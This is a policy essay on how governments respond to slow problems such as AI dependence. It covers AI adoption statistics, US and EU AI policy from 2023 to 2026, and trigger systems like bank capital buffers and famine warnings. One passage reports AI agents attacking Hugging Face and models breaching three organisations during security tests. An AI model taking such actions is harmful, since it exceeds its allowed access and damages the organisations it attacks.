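Three well-known cases cannot show how often governments overreact, because people remember such cases for their drama. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, covers 88 cases that other writers had described as unnecessary regulation of health or environmental risks. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

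| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases were saccharin, food irradiation, a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight, and the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. The swine flu campaign shows how a government can overreact when it moves fast. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January, President Ford decided by late March to vaccinate the whole population, saying that one should "gamble on the side of caution". An adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a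 clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign over a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. The direct costs, damages and legal bills totaled over $200 million.

Even so, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong at the time. The new strain resembled the 1918 flu, and the 1957 pandemic had cost $7 billion. A precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

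Hansen and Tickner conclude in their review that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The review draws on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) disputes how they sorted the cases. He objects that they labelled highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, which could hide false alarms. The Scientific Alliance, a campaigning group critical of the precautionary principle, argues on Cambridge Network that the review defines false alarms too strictly and complains that it considers the MMR question unsettled. The complaint about MMR is mistaken, because the review lists MMR as an alarm on which regulators never acted and reports that literature reviews found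 no good evidence of a link with autism.

The four confirmed false alarms are a minimum, and the undecided cases matter more to the total. If every undecided case eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent of the list. There could be more if Cox is right about some of the "real" risks.

It is also unclear how well the list represents regulation in general, because it comes largely from a few books by critics of regulation. It leaves out excessive rules that nobody complained about in print and the many rules that nobody disputes. The agency's volumes set out to collect neglected warnings, so the number of cases in them cannot show how common neglected warnings are either, although Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are rare by comparison.

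The review has a more basic limitation for slow problems, because its test is whether the risk was real, not whether the response was the right size. Opioids would count as a real risk under its rules, regardless of what happened to the patients whose treatment stopped overnight. The Scientific Alliance makes a similar point about asbestos, accepting the danger but arguing that a blanket ban goes too far for old ceiling coatings that contain very little of it. The review also barely covers the kind of overcorrection that might follow slowly growing dependence on AI, since none of the four false alarms came after years of official neglect.

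The review shows that claims of overreaction need checking. The reviewers judged at least 28 of the 88 supposed false alarms to be real risks, and in 11 others no regulator had acted. If critics call a future AI rule hysterical, that alone will be weak evidence that it is an overreaction.

### Which parts recur

The main response came late in all three histories, but not for lack of information. Prices, overdose deaths and interrupted gas supplies had all been on record for years. People also gained from waiting, through lower taxes, prescription sales or cheap gas, while most of the harm came later or fell on others. The benefits office that saves on wages also gains from waiting, but its dependence on AI may not be on record.

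The delay was probably ended by an election for pensions and by a war for gas, while opioid prescribing changed course without any single event. The gas cuts of 2006 and 2009 show that even a dramatic warning may bring only partial action, so the first serious AI outage may not bring a full response either.

Sudden national changes appear less consistently in these cases than the theory suggests. Pension policy changed suddenly, and so did gas policy, though Russia forced much of the gas change. Opioid prescribing fell gradually over twelve years. Overcorrection is clear only for some opioid patients. The pension law roughly closed the gap it addressed, and the gas ban has not yet closed its gap.

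Three cases cannot show how common this pattern is, particularly since all of them ended in a substantial response. Problems that governments handle smoothly rarely become famous, and some neglected problems end in catastrophe before any correction, as in the Somali famine of 2011.

The gas and opioid cases differ most in the alternatives people had. When Russian gas stopped, Europe had LNG terminals, reversible pipelines and some stored gas, so it paid heavily but kept its homes heated. Many patients who lost their opioids had no other treatment ready. Hansen and Tickner also found that mistakes did less damage when alternatives existed, in the false alarms they studied. If a ministry banned the benefits office's AI tool soon after buying it, the ban would cause some inconvenience. After eight years of unfilled posts, the same ban would leave most claims undecided until the ministry had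 hired and trained new staff.

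## AI dependence and government attention since 2022

Officials had years of figures on pensions, opioids and Russian gas that they could have acted on. No government appears to publish a comparable series on AI dependence, and the available figures measure adoption or delegation.

### Figures on AI use

The longest American series comes from the Census Bureau, which has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. That month, 3.7 per cent said they had used it in the previous two weeks. Allen reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that the share grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. That took it to just under 10 per cent.

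Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent. By early October 2026 the share had reached 24.6 per cent, according to the fortnightly results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The new wording therefore added about as much to the figure as the next eleven months of growth.

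That growth came in steps too small to make news, with the share rising by an average of 0.3 percentage points between surveys and never moving by more than 1.4. Small movements can also mislead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, because the share using it had slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent. On the broader question, the share of large companies using AI then rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October.

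The wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that, in the first survey to use the new name, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Among firms that gave a definite answer, "yes" rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, so the fall in the overall "yes" share probably doesn't mean that firms had stopped using AI.

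Estimates of adoption also depend on whom researchers count. Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025:

| What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that had used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Workers who used generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Workers who used it in their jobs every day | 12% |
| Workers employed by firms that used AI | 78% |

Firm size probably explains most of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. In the United States, 95 per cent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the largest 1 per cent employ more than half of all workers and use AI most. An official could cite the 18 per cent figure to call AI marginal or the 78 per cent figure to call it nearly universal.

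Adoption can also be shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the Census survey, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the questionnaire.

AI companies publish much higher figures on delegation. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic claims that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure is the company's own measurement, and it does not show whether Anthropic's engineers could still meet their deadlines if they wrote the code by hand.

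American federal agencies list their uses of AI every year. They reported roughly 700 in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2025 list had 3,611, about half of them deployed or being piloted. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a rise of 105 per cent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported nearly 70 per cent, because they used different totals for 2024.

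Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 because it listed research projects it had previously left out, and without NASA the total would have grown by about 51 per cent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that some offices are unsure what to report. Still, generative AI seems to have spread quickly. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that listed generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year.

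A list of AI uses is still a poor guide to delegation, and a worse one to dependence, because it doesn't show how many people use each system. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a chatbot with over 95,000 users, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), but it would count as one use, the same as a trial with five users.

### What is known about dependence

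Few executives report that AI is reducing their staff as it did at the benefits office, which lost more than a fifth of its clerks in its first three years. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

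A few firms could be reducing staff quickly without changing the average much, and people can lose skills without losing their jobs. Still, these answers suggest that dependence was low in most firms in early 2026.

The evidence on small businesses is more mixed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), only 6 per cent said AI was enabling them to cut staff, but 78 per cent of users said that limiting their access would slow their growth. Slower growth does not mean that necessary work would go undone, and the Chamber, which lobbies for business, has a reason to present AI as essential. It also puts AI adoption among small businesses at 66 per cent, about three times the Census Bureau's figures for small firms.

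Parts of the American government look more like the benefits office. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that, according to an IT official at the Agriculture Department, staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to check what the AI does. FedTech describes how the agency that runs Medicare, which receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, uses some 250 AI models to pick out suspicious claims. Without them, each investigator would have at least 8,000 claims a day to look through, or less than four seconds for each. But nobody planned to check every claim by hand, so the agency's reliance on AI depends on how many of those checks are necessary.

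At Veterans Affairs, an automated system helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. If the system failed, the average might return to 141 days, or rise higher if experienced staff had left in the meantime. The department's reported accuracy also depended on the indicator used, at 94 per cent for individual issues but 83 per cent for whole claims. Both figures could be true of the same work, since a claim with three issues would be entirely correct about 83 per cent of the time if each issue independently had a 94 per cent chance of being correct.

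In the benefits office, the tool came first and the staff slowly left. The order was different in federal agencies. At the Agriculture Department, staff cuts left too few people to check the AI. Dependence can therefore rise within a year or two because of a decision unrelated to AI. Cuts may also remove the people who maintain the tools. Government auditors warned that the federal tax agency had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to FedTech.

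The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Given the margin of error, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

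The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies after AI arrived, and busier doctors may miss more. If the result is right, staff numbers would not show the loss, because the same doctors would still finish the work on time but do it less well.

Italy provided a more direct test when its users suddenly lost access to ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

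The fall in programmers' output is striking because ChatGPT was only four months old. The recovery is harder to interpret, since Italians also increased their use of tools for bypassing online blocks, and some programmers may have recovered their output by regaining access to ChatGPT.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in 2026 was another chance to see what users could do without a service. But users who switched to a competing model would have shown only that they did not depend on Fable 5 in particular. To measure dependence on AI in general, researchers would have to count the work left undone when no substitute was available.

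### Government attention, year by year

Researchers have no standard count of government attention to AI. The Comparative Agendas Project, which extends Baumgartner and Jones's method to many countries, sorts laws and hearings into broad topics, and AI is not one of them. Stanford's AI Index counted 49 AI laws in American states in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025. The matching totals for 2024 and 2025 don't show that lawmaking levelled off, because the two sources may define an AI law differently.

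| Year | AI use in the United States | Main government responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.7% of firms (September); about 700 federal uses | Short bans in New York City schools and Italy; President Biden's order on AI safety |
| 2024 | About 6% of firms (September); 2,133 federal uses | The EU's AI Act enters into force; California's governor vetoes a safety bill |
| 2025 | Almost 10% of firms (September), then 17–18% on the broader question; 3,611 federal uses | President Trump revokes Biden's order; the Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws |
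| 2026 | 25% of firms (November) | The EU delays its high-risk duties; Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord; Democrats win Congress |

New York City's education department imposed one of the first restrictions in January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it blocked the tool on school devices and networks. It lifted the block in May, when the head of the city's schools admitted that fear had led the department to overlook the tool's potential. Italy's data protection authority, which had also restricted ChatGPT, let it return in late April after OpenAI added privacy notices and a check on users' ages.

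Governments took larger measures after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added a chapter on them during the negotiations. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

American federal policy then moved away from regulation while AI use kept growing. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That summer Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years, until the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

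The EU also delayed part of its AI Act. The Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who receives public benefits, so that people can oversee and override them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a month earlier the EU postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

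This part of existing law comes closest to addressing dependence, but it would have left most of the problem unsolved. Even if the benefits office had its 16 remaining clerks check and override the tool, it still could not decide 1,200 claims a week without it.

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. About ten weeks after OpenAI's discovery, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Illinois also passed an AI audit law.

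Congress had started work on AI legislation before these incidents. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July. In November, Trahan rewrote it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

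By then voters had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

### Events, trends and missing signals

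Government attention has not tracked AI use. Attention surged in 2023, when fewer than 4 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. That share more than doubled over the next two years, while federal policy loosened. In 2026 the accord followed a set of incidents within weeks, although AI use grew as gradually that year as before.

The government reacted even faster to a scandal at Nvidia. In late October *The New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Lau and colleagues write that within three weeks the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. By early December, they add, members of both parties wanted tighter export controls in the annual defence bill, and two congressional panels had questioned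 the chief executive. Some members of Congress had worried about the chip trade for years before the scandal made it urgent.

Data centres are an exception. They spread gradually, without a single disaster, but still became an election issue, probably because people could see the buildings and worried about their electricity bills. A slow problem can therefore reach the agenda if it has visible costs along the way. In the benefits office, AI dependence lowers the wage bill for eight years, so its visible effect during that time is a saving.

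In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht predicted much of this pattern. He argued that AI's effects on jobs might grow so slowly that no single month's change would make headlines, and that a shock might draw attention to the wrong issue. He also thought the first shock would harden political positions, so later shocks would have less influence. Trahan's rewrite of the bill is some evidence against that last claim, since it followed the July incidents, which were not the first shock.

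Neither the accord nor the main bills appear to deal with how offices would work without AI. Crowell & Moring list the new majority's likely priorities as data centres, the safety of advanced models, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. In November a group of House members also launched an AI caucus, whose work will include responding rapidly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. That could help after an outage, but the loss of three clerks a year would never trigger a response.

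This silence fits Jones and Baumgartner's theory, but it would also be reasonable if dependence on AI were still low. If nine in ten executives are right that AI has not affected employment at their firms, most firms do not yet have a problem for government to address. The evidence that government has neglected the problem is stronger in federal agencies, where an official has said there are too few people to check the AI. But nobody has published how much of the agencies' work would stop without it.

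### Whether governments have overcorrected

The bans of 2023 are the clearest candidates for overreaction. New York's schools gained little from blocking a tool that pupils could open on their phones, and the department soon reversed its decision. Italy's order reduced programmers' output, but it also brought users new privacy protections. Both bans were quick reactions to a new product that nobody had relied on for long, so they were easy to reverse and cannot show what a government would do after years of neglect.

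In May 2026 an analyst at the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, accused the White House of "a textbook overcorrection". In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he complained that some officials wanted to regulate AI like a new drug after seeing how well recent models found weaknesses in software. But the main result four months later was an accord that companies could leave without penalty, so the officials' talk of strict regulation is weak evidence of overcorrection.

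Other measures are harder to judge. A revised bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which might go well beyond the enforcement problems revealed by the Nvidia scandal. The limits on data centres are real restrictions, and some may cause towns to lose more in jobs and tax revenue than they save in electricity or water. Neither the bill nor the limits were a response to dependence on AI.

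Most of the record since 2023 has therefore been delay, voluntary pledges and state laws. In the model, the state laws are partial responses, and a three-year block on new state rules would prevent more of them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's president replies that differing state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Both could be right, and the theory predicts only that a block would make a later national response more likely to be large.

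### Other explanations

Disagreement, rather than a lack of attention, has kept Congress from passing a comprehensive law on AI safety. Few issues had more attention in late 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted her changes, and that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Such disagreement may also explain why the president and the Commerce Department acted within weeks while Congress was still drafting. Dependence on AI has not yet reached the stage where disagreement is the main obstacle to legislation.

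Lobbying probably slowed some laws. CCIA claims that a single federal rulebook would save the government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The industry has also lost several times. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto, and Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. Lobbying explains little about the government's response to dependence so far, because there have been no bills on dependence for companies to oppose.

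Competition with China explains the direction of American policy better than its timing. Trump regards the AI industry as vital to global competition and to the stock market, which gives him a constant reason to avoid regulating it. But the rivalry has also prompted demands for stricter chip controls, so it does not always lead to less regulation.

Partisan aims may matter more from January 2027. An election probably ended the delay over pensions in 1950, and Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's chip exports. But unlike Truman's party in 1950, which held both Congress and the White House, these Democrats will face a president who can veto their bills. If a large AI law passed soon after a change in party control, while the problem stayed the same, that would support the partisan explanation over the one based on a slow build-up of errors.

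Several findings would count against the theory as it applies to AI dependence. If a government gradually hired reserve staff as its offices lost the ability to work without AI, and no outage, scandal or standing rule had led it to do so, that would show that officials can respond in proportion to a slow signal. If ministers had good figures on dependence, debated them every year and still did nothing, lobbying or rivalry with China would explain their inaction better than scarce attention. If tests found that most offices could manage well without AI, the silence since 2022 would have been proportionate.

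Continued government silence on AI dependence would not show whether the model is right, because most of its paths begin with years of little or no action. A sudden law after the first major outage would be only slightly more informative, since almost any theory of politics predicts a reaction to a disaster. To tell a late correction from an overreaction, researchers would have to measure how much offices depend on AI before an outage happens.

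## Systems that tie action to a slow indicator

Measuring dependence on AI would not by itself make governments act on it. European governments knew for years how much gas they bought from Russia, and went on buying it. One remedy is a trigger, an indicator value at which a stated action is due. Bank regulators, an aid agency and pension ministries have all used triggers, with mixed results. In Somalia in 2011, by contrast, forecasters predicted the famine well, but nobody had tied any action to their forecasts.

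### Bank capital and the credit gap

Banking crises often follow years in which households and firms borrow faster than the economy grows. Few loans go bad during such a boom, so banks see little need for extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs their losses. After the 2008 crisis, international regulators agreed on a capital buffer that national authorities can require during a boom and release when trouble comes.

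The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation. Regulators add up all borrowing by households and non-financial firms, express it as a percentage of GDP, and subtract the long-term trend of that percentage. The result is the credit gap. For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the guide is:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

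The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points and stays at 2.5 per cent when the gap is above 10. The percentage applies to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. If credit is 156 per cent of GDP and the trend is 150, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 per cent. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need another £2.5 billion of capital. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

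The committee chose the credit gap after comparing it with several other indicators. Loan losses are low in every boom, so regulators can't use them to tell a mild boom from a dangerous one. Property prices tend to fall back towards their trend long before a crisis, so regulators who followed them would release the buffer too early. The credit gap rose smoothly before the most serious crises. The committee also counted loans from all lenders, partly so that the indicator would still include lending that moved outside the banks.

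The gap can still mislead. Suppose credit and its trend are both 150 per cent of GDP, and GDP then falls by 4 per cent with no new lending. The ratio rises to 156.25, and if the trend has not moved, the guide gives a buffer of 1.3 per cent during a recession. For this reason, regulators must calculate and publish the guide but may set a different buffer if they explain why.

A less obvious problem is that the trend rises with the credit ratio. Its formula fits a straight line exactly, so if the ratio rose by 3 points every year, the gap would be zero however high the ratio went. A long boom also pulls the trend up, which can keep the gap low for years afterwards.

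In Britain, for example, borrowing fell relative to GDP after 2008 while the trend still reflected the boom, so the gap was negative and the guide gave a buffer of zero. The Bank of England nevertheless raised its buffer to 1 per cent by late 2018, cut it to zero when the pandemic struck in March 2020, and rebuilt it to 2 per cent by July 2023. Hong Kong followed its version of the guide more closely and reached the full 2.5 per cent in 2019. The US Federal Reserve had never raised its buffer above zero by the end of 2025.

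The EU put the Basel guidance into law through a 2013 directive (ESRB, 2014). The ECB (2019) describes the European approach as "guided discretion", in which regulators weigh the gap against other indicators and their own judgment. Many European regulators have since moved further from the guide by requiring some buffer even in ordinary times, so they no longer have to spot a boom before acting. The Basel Committee endorsed this practice in 2022. In August 2026, the consolidated rules on the website of the BIS, the central banks' own bank, still included guidance on operating the buffer.

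Researchers disagree about how good the indicator is. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but uses data from a large set of countries and crises to defend the gap as a robust single warning of financial trouble. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, argues from a sample of EU countries that the gap is not always the best indicator of the loan losses a buffer has to cover. The committee picked the 2 and 10 point limits using past crises, so the guide's good record in those crises is partly a result of that choice.

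### Famine warnings in Somalia

In August 2010 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the American government, forecast poor rains in East Africa. Tatalovic's *Forecasters 'warned of Horn of Africa drought' last year* quotes one of its forecasters as "very confident" that the October to December rains would be poor. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) found that the bulletins soon became dire, warning that herding families in southern and central Somalia were likely to become "extremely food insecure". According to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), the warnings continued for 11 months and included a specific famine warning in March 2011. The United Nations declared famine in July 2011.

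ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* reports that aid did not expand until the UN declared famine. The UN had asked donors for roughly $530 million for Somalia at the start of that year, and it doubled the request to about $1.06 billion only after the declaration.

About 120,000 people had already died by the day of the declaration, according to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). The total was almost 260,000. That figure appears in Socialism Or Your Money Back's blog post *Life is not cheap death is* (2013) and matches the estimate of 258,000 by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Even aid that worked instantly that day would have come too late for nearly half of those who died.

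The definition of famine made a late response almost inevitable. Officials declare a famine when at least 20 per cent of households face extreme food shortages, acute malnutrition exceeds 30 per cent, and more than 2 people in every 10,000 die each day. At that rate, a district of 100,000 people loses about 600 a month. In the 2011 surveys, FEWS NET (2012) found that malnutrition exceeded its threshold in 11 of 16 places, but death rates exceeded theirs in only five. Malnutrition alone, or the failed rains, would have been an earlier signal, but no donor had promised to act when either passed a given level.

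A promise of money would not have solved everything, because funding is only one of the five conditions ENN lists for a timely response. The others are presence, access, the capacity to operate, and legal protection for aid workers, and several of the five were missing. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the famine area and had driven out many agencies, and American counter-terrorism law exposed agencies to prosecution if their supplies reached the group.

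Fear of a false alarm may also have delayed action. In a comment on Aid Thoughts' *Famine prediction bleg* (2011), one aid worker recalled that charities pressed the American government in private but avoided the word "famine" in public because they feared criticism for using it loosely. According to Global Issues, some critics think the warnings came late and understated the crisis, though the March warning came four months before the declaration.

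*Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a report by the research institute Chatham House, finds that responses to food emergencies in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel have repeatedly come late over three decades, even though warning systems have become better than ever. But when forecasters warned in early 2017 of another famine in Somalia, donors paid much sooner and no famine followed, although tens of thousands of people still died. Agencies could also reach more of the country by then, so the earlier funding may not be the only reason famine was avoided.

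### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

A river forecast changes within days, so it is not a slow indicator, but the Bangladeshi system is the clearest test of agreeing on action in advance. Before the 2020 monsoon, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and its partners settled which forecast would release money, what it would pay for, and which UN emergency fund would provide it. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe two triggers, both based on a gauge on the Jamuna River:

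| | Forecast needed | Date met | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | More than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, of a flow expected once in five years | 4 July | WFP phoned households to check their details |
| Activation | Water 85 cm above the official danger level, five days ahead | 11 July | WFP had to release the money |

The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. 23,434 households each received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* puts the amount at $53 and calls the transfer the fastest in the fund's history, 100 days quicker than in the 2019 flood. But some households were not paid until 30 July, after the water had peaked in many villages.

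The evaluation used an unplanned comparison group. WFP had time to hire only one mobile payment company, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account received nothing. Ten to 12 weeks later, Pople and colleagues surveyed by phone 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 of those left out. The two groups were similar in age, housing and phone use, though the recipients were slightly better educated. Nobody had recorded the households' incomes before the flood, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

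| | Left out | Selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals on the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The effect on hunger is the largest, but it comes from a smaller survey that asked people to recall the flood five months after it happened. By then, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, while adults in the paid households were eating better.

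These results compare early cash with no cash. Normal aid would have arrived at about the time of the first survey, so the comparison shows what families gained during the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for aid. It cannot show whether cash sent the day after the flood would have worked as well. Pople and colleagues claimed in an earlier draft that acting even one day sooner improved people's lives. In the 2026 version, one extra day is associated with small gains in two of the eight main outcomes, but neither gain is statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and the article calls these results exploratory.

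Forecasts for the Jamuna are very accurate, so false alarms are rare. A false alarm also wastes little money, because the payments still go to poor families who spend most of the money on food. If one alarm in four were false, WFP would pay about $71 for each household that was actually flooded, instead of $53.

### Pension ages and life expectancy

Life expectancy changes much more slowly. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms*, which covers mostly rich countries, reports that life expectancy at 65 has risen by less than a year per decade since about 2012. Each year's rise is too small to make news, but it adds to the cost of pensions if the pension age stays the same.

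Governments have used automatic pension rules since the 1930s. Denmark, for example, tied pensions to prices in 1933. In a study for the OECD, De Tavernier and Boulhol count seven countries that link the pension age or other conditions for retirement to life expectancy. Finland raises its pension age by two-thirds of the increase in life expectancy, so when life expectancy rises by 12 months, people work eight months longer and draw a pension for four months longer.

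Estonia is about to link its pension age to life expectancy for the first time. ERR News' *Estonia to raise pension age to 65 years, 4 months in 2029* reports that the social affairs ministry calculated the new age from average life expectancy at 65 over 2021 to 2025. A bad year, such as one with a pandemic, counts for only a fifth of that average. The law requires the government to set the age two years ahead, so people have time to adjust.

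A pension age linked to life expectancy also rises more slowly when life expectancy does. Men's life expectancy at 65 in OECD countries rose by 1.6 years a decade between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, and by 0.9 years a decade after that. A one-for-one link would have raised the pension age by about 19 months a decade in the first period and 11 months a decade in the second. A timetable fixed in the 1990s would have kept raising it at the earlier rate.

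Several parliaments have abolished, suspended or weakened these links. Slovakia's took effect in 2017 and raised the pension age by about two months a year. In 2019 parliament abolished it and capped the age at 64. Hwang, also writing for the OECD, warned that under the policies then in force, pension spending would grow by 6 percentage points of GDP between 2019 and 2050, though the cap was only one cause. Reforms that came into force in 2023 restore the link from 2030, according to European Pensions' *Slovakia's pension future 'hinges on the success' of pillar II*. Italy suspended its link for some workers until 2026, as an earlier edition of the OECD's *Recent pension reforms* reported. The Netherlands froze its pension age for two years, then weakened its link to two-thirds of gains in life expectancy.

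Fixed timetables are no safer. France legislated to raise its pension age from 62 to 64, then suspended the reform. European Pensions' *OECD urges France to revive pension reform* reports that the OECD wants France to resume it and eventually link the pension age to an indicator.

De Tavernier and Boulhol argue that a link makes inaction harder, because politicians who want to stop an increase must openly vote against it. They expect a link to fail if it cuts pensions people already receive or raises the pension age too quickly. Slovakia's link raised the pension age by two months a year, which was evidently fast enough to provoke a reversal.

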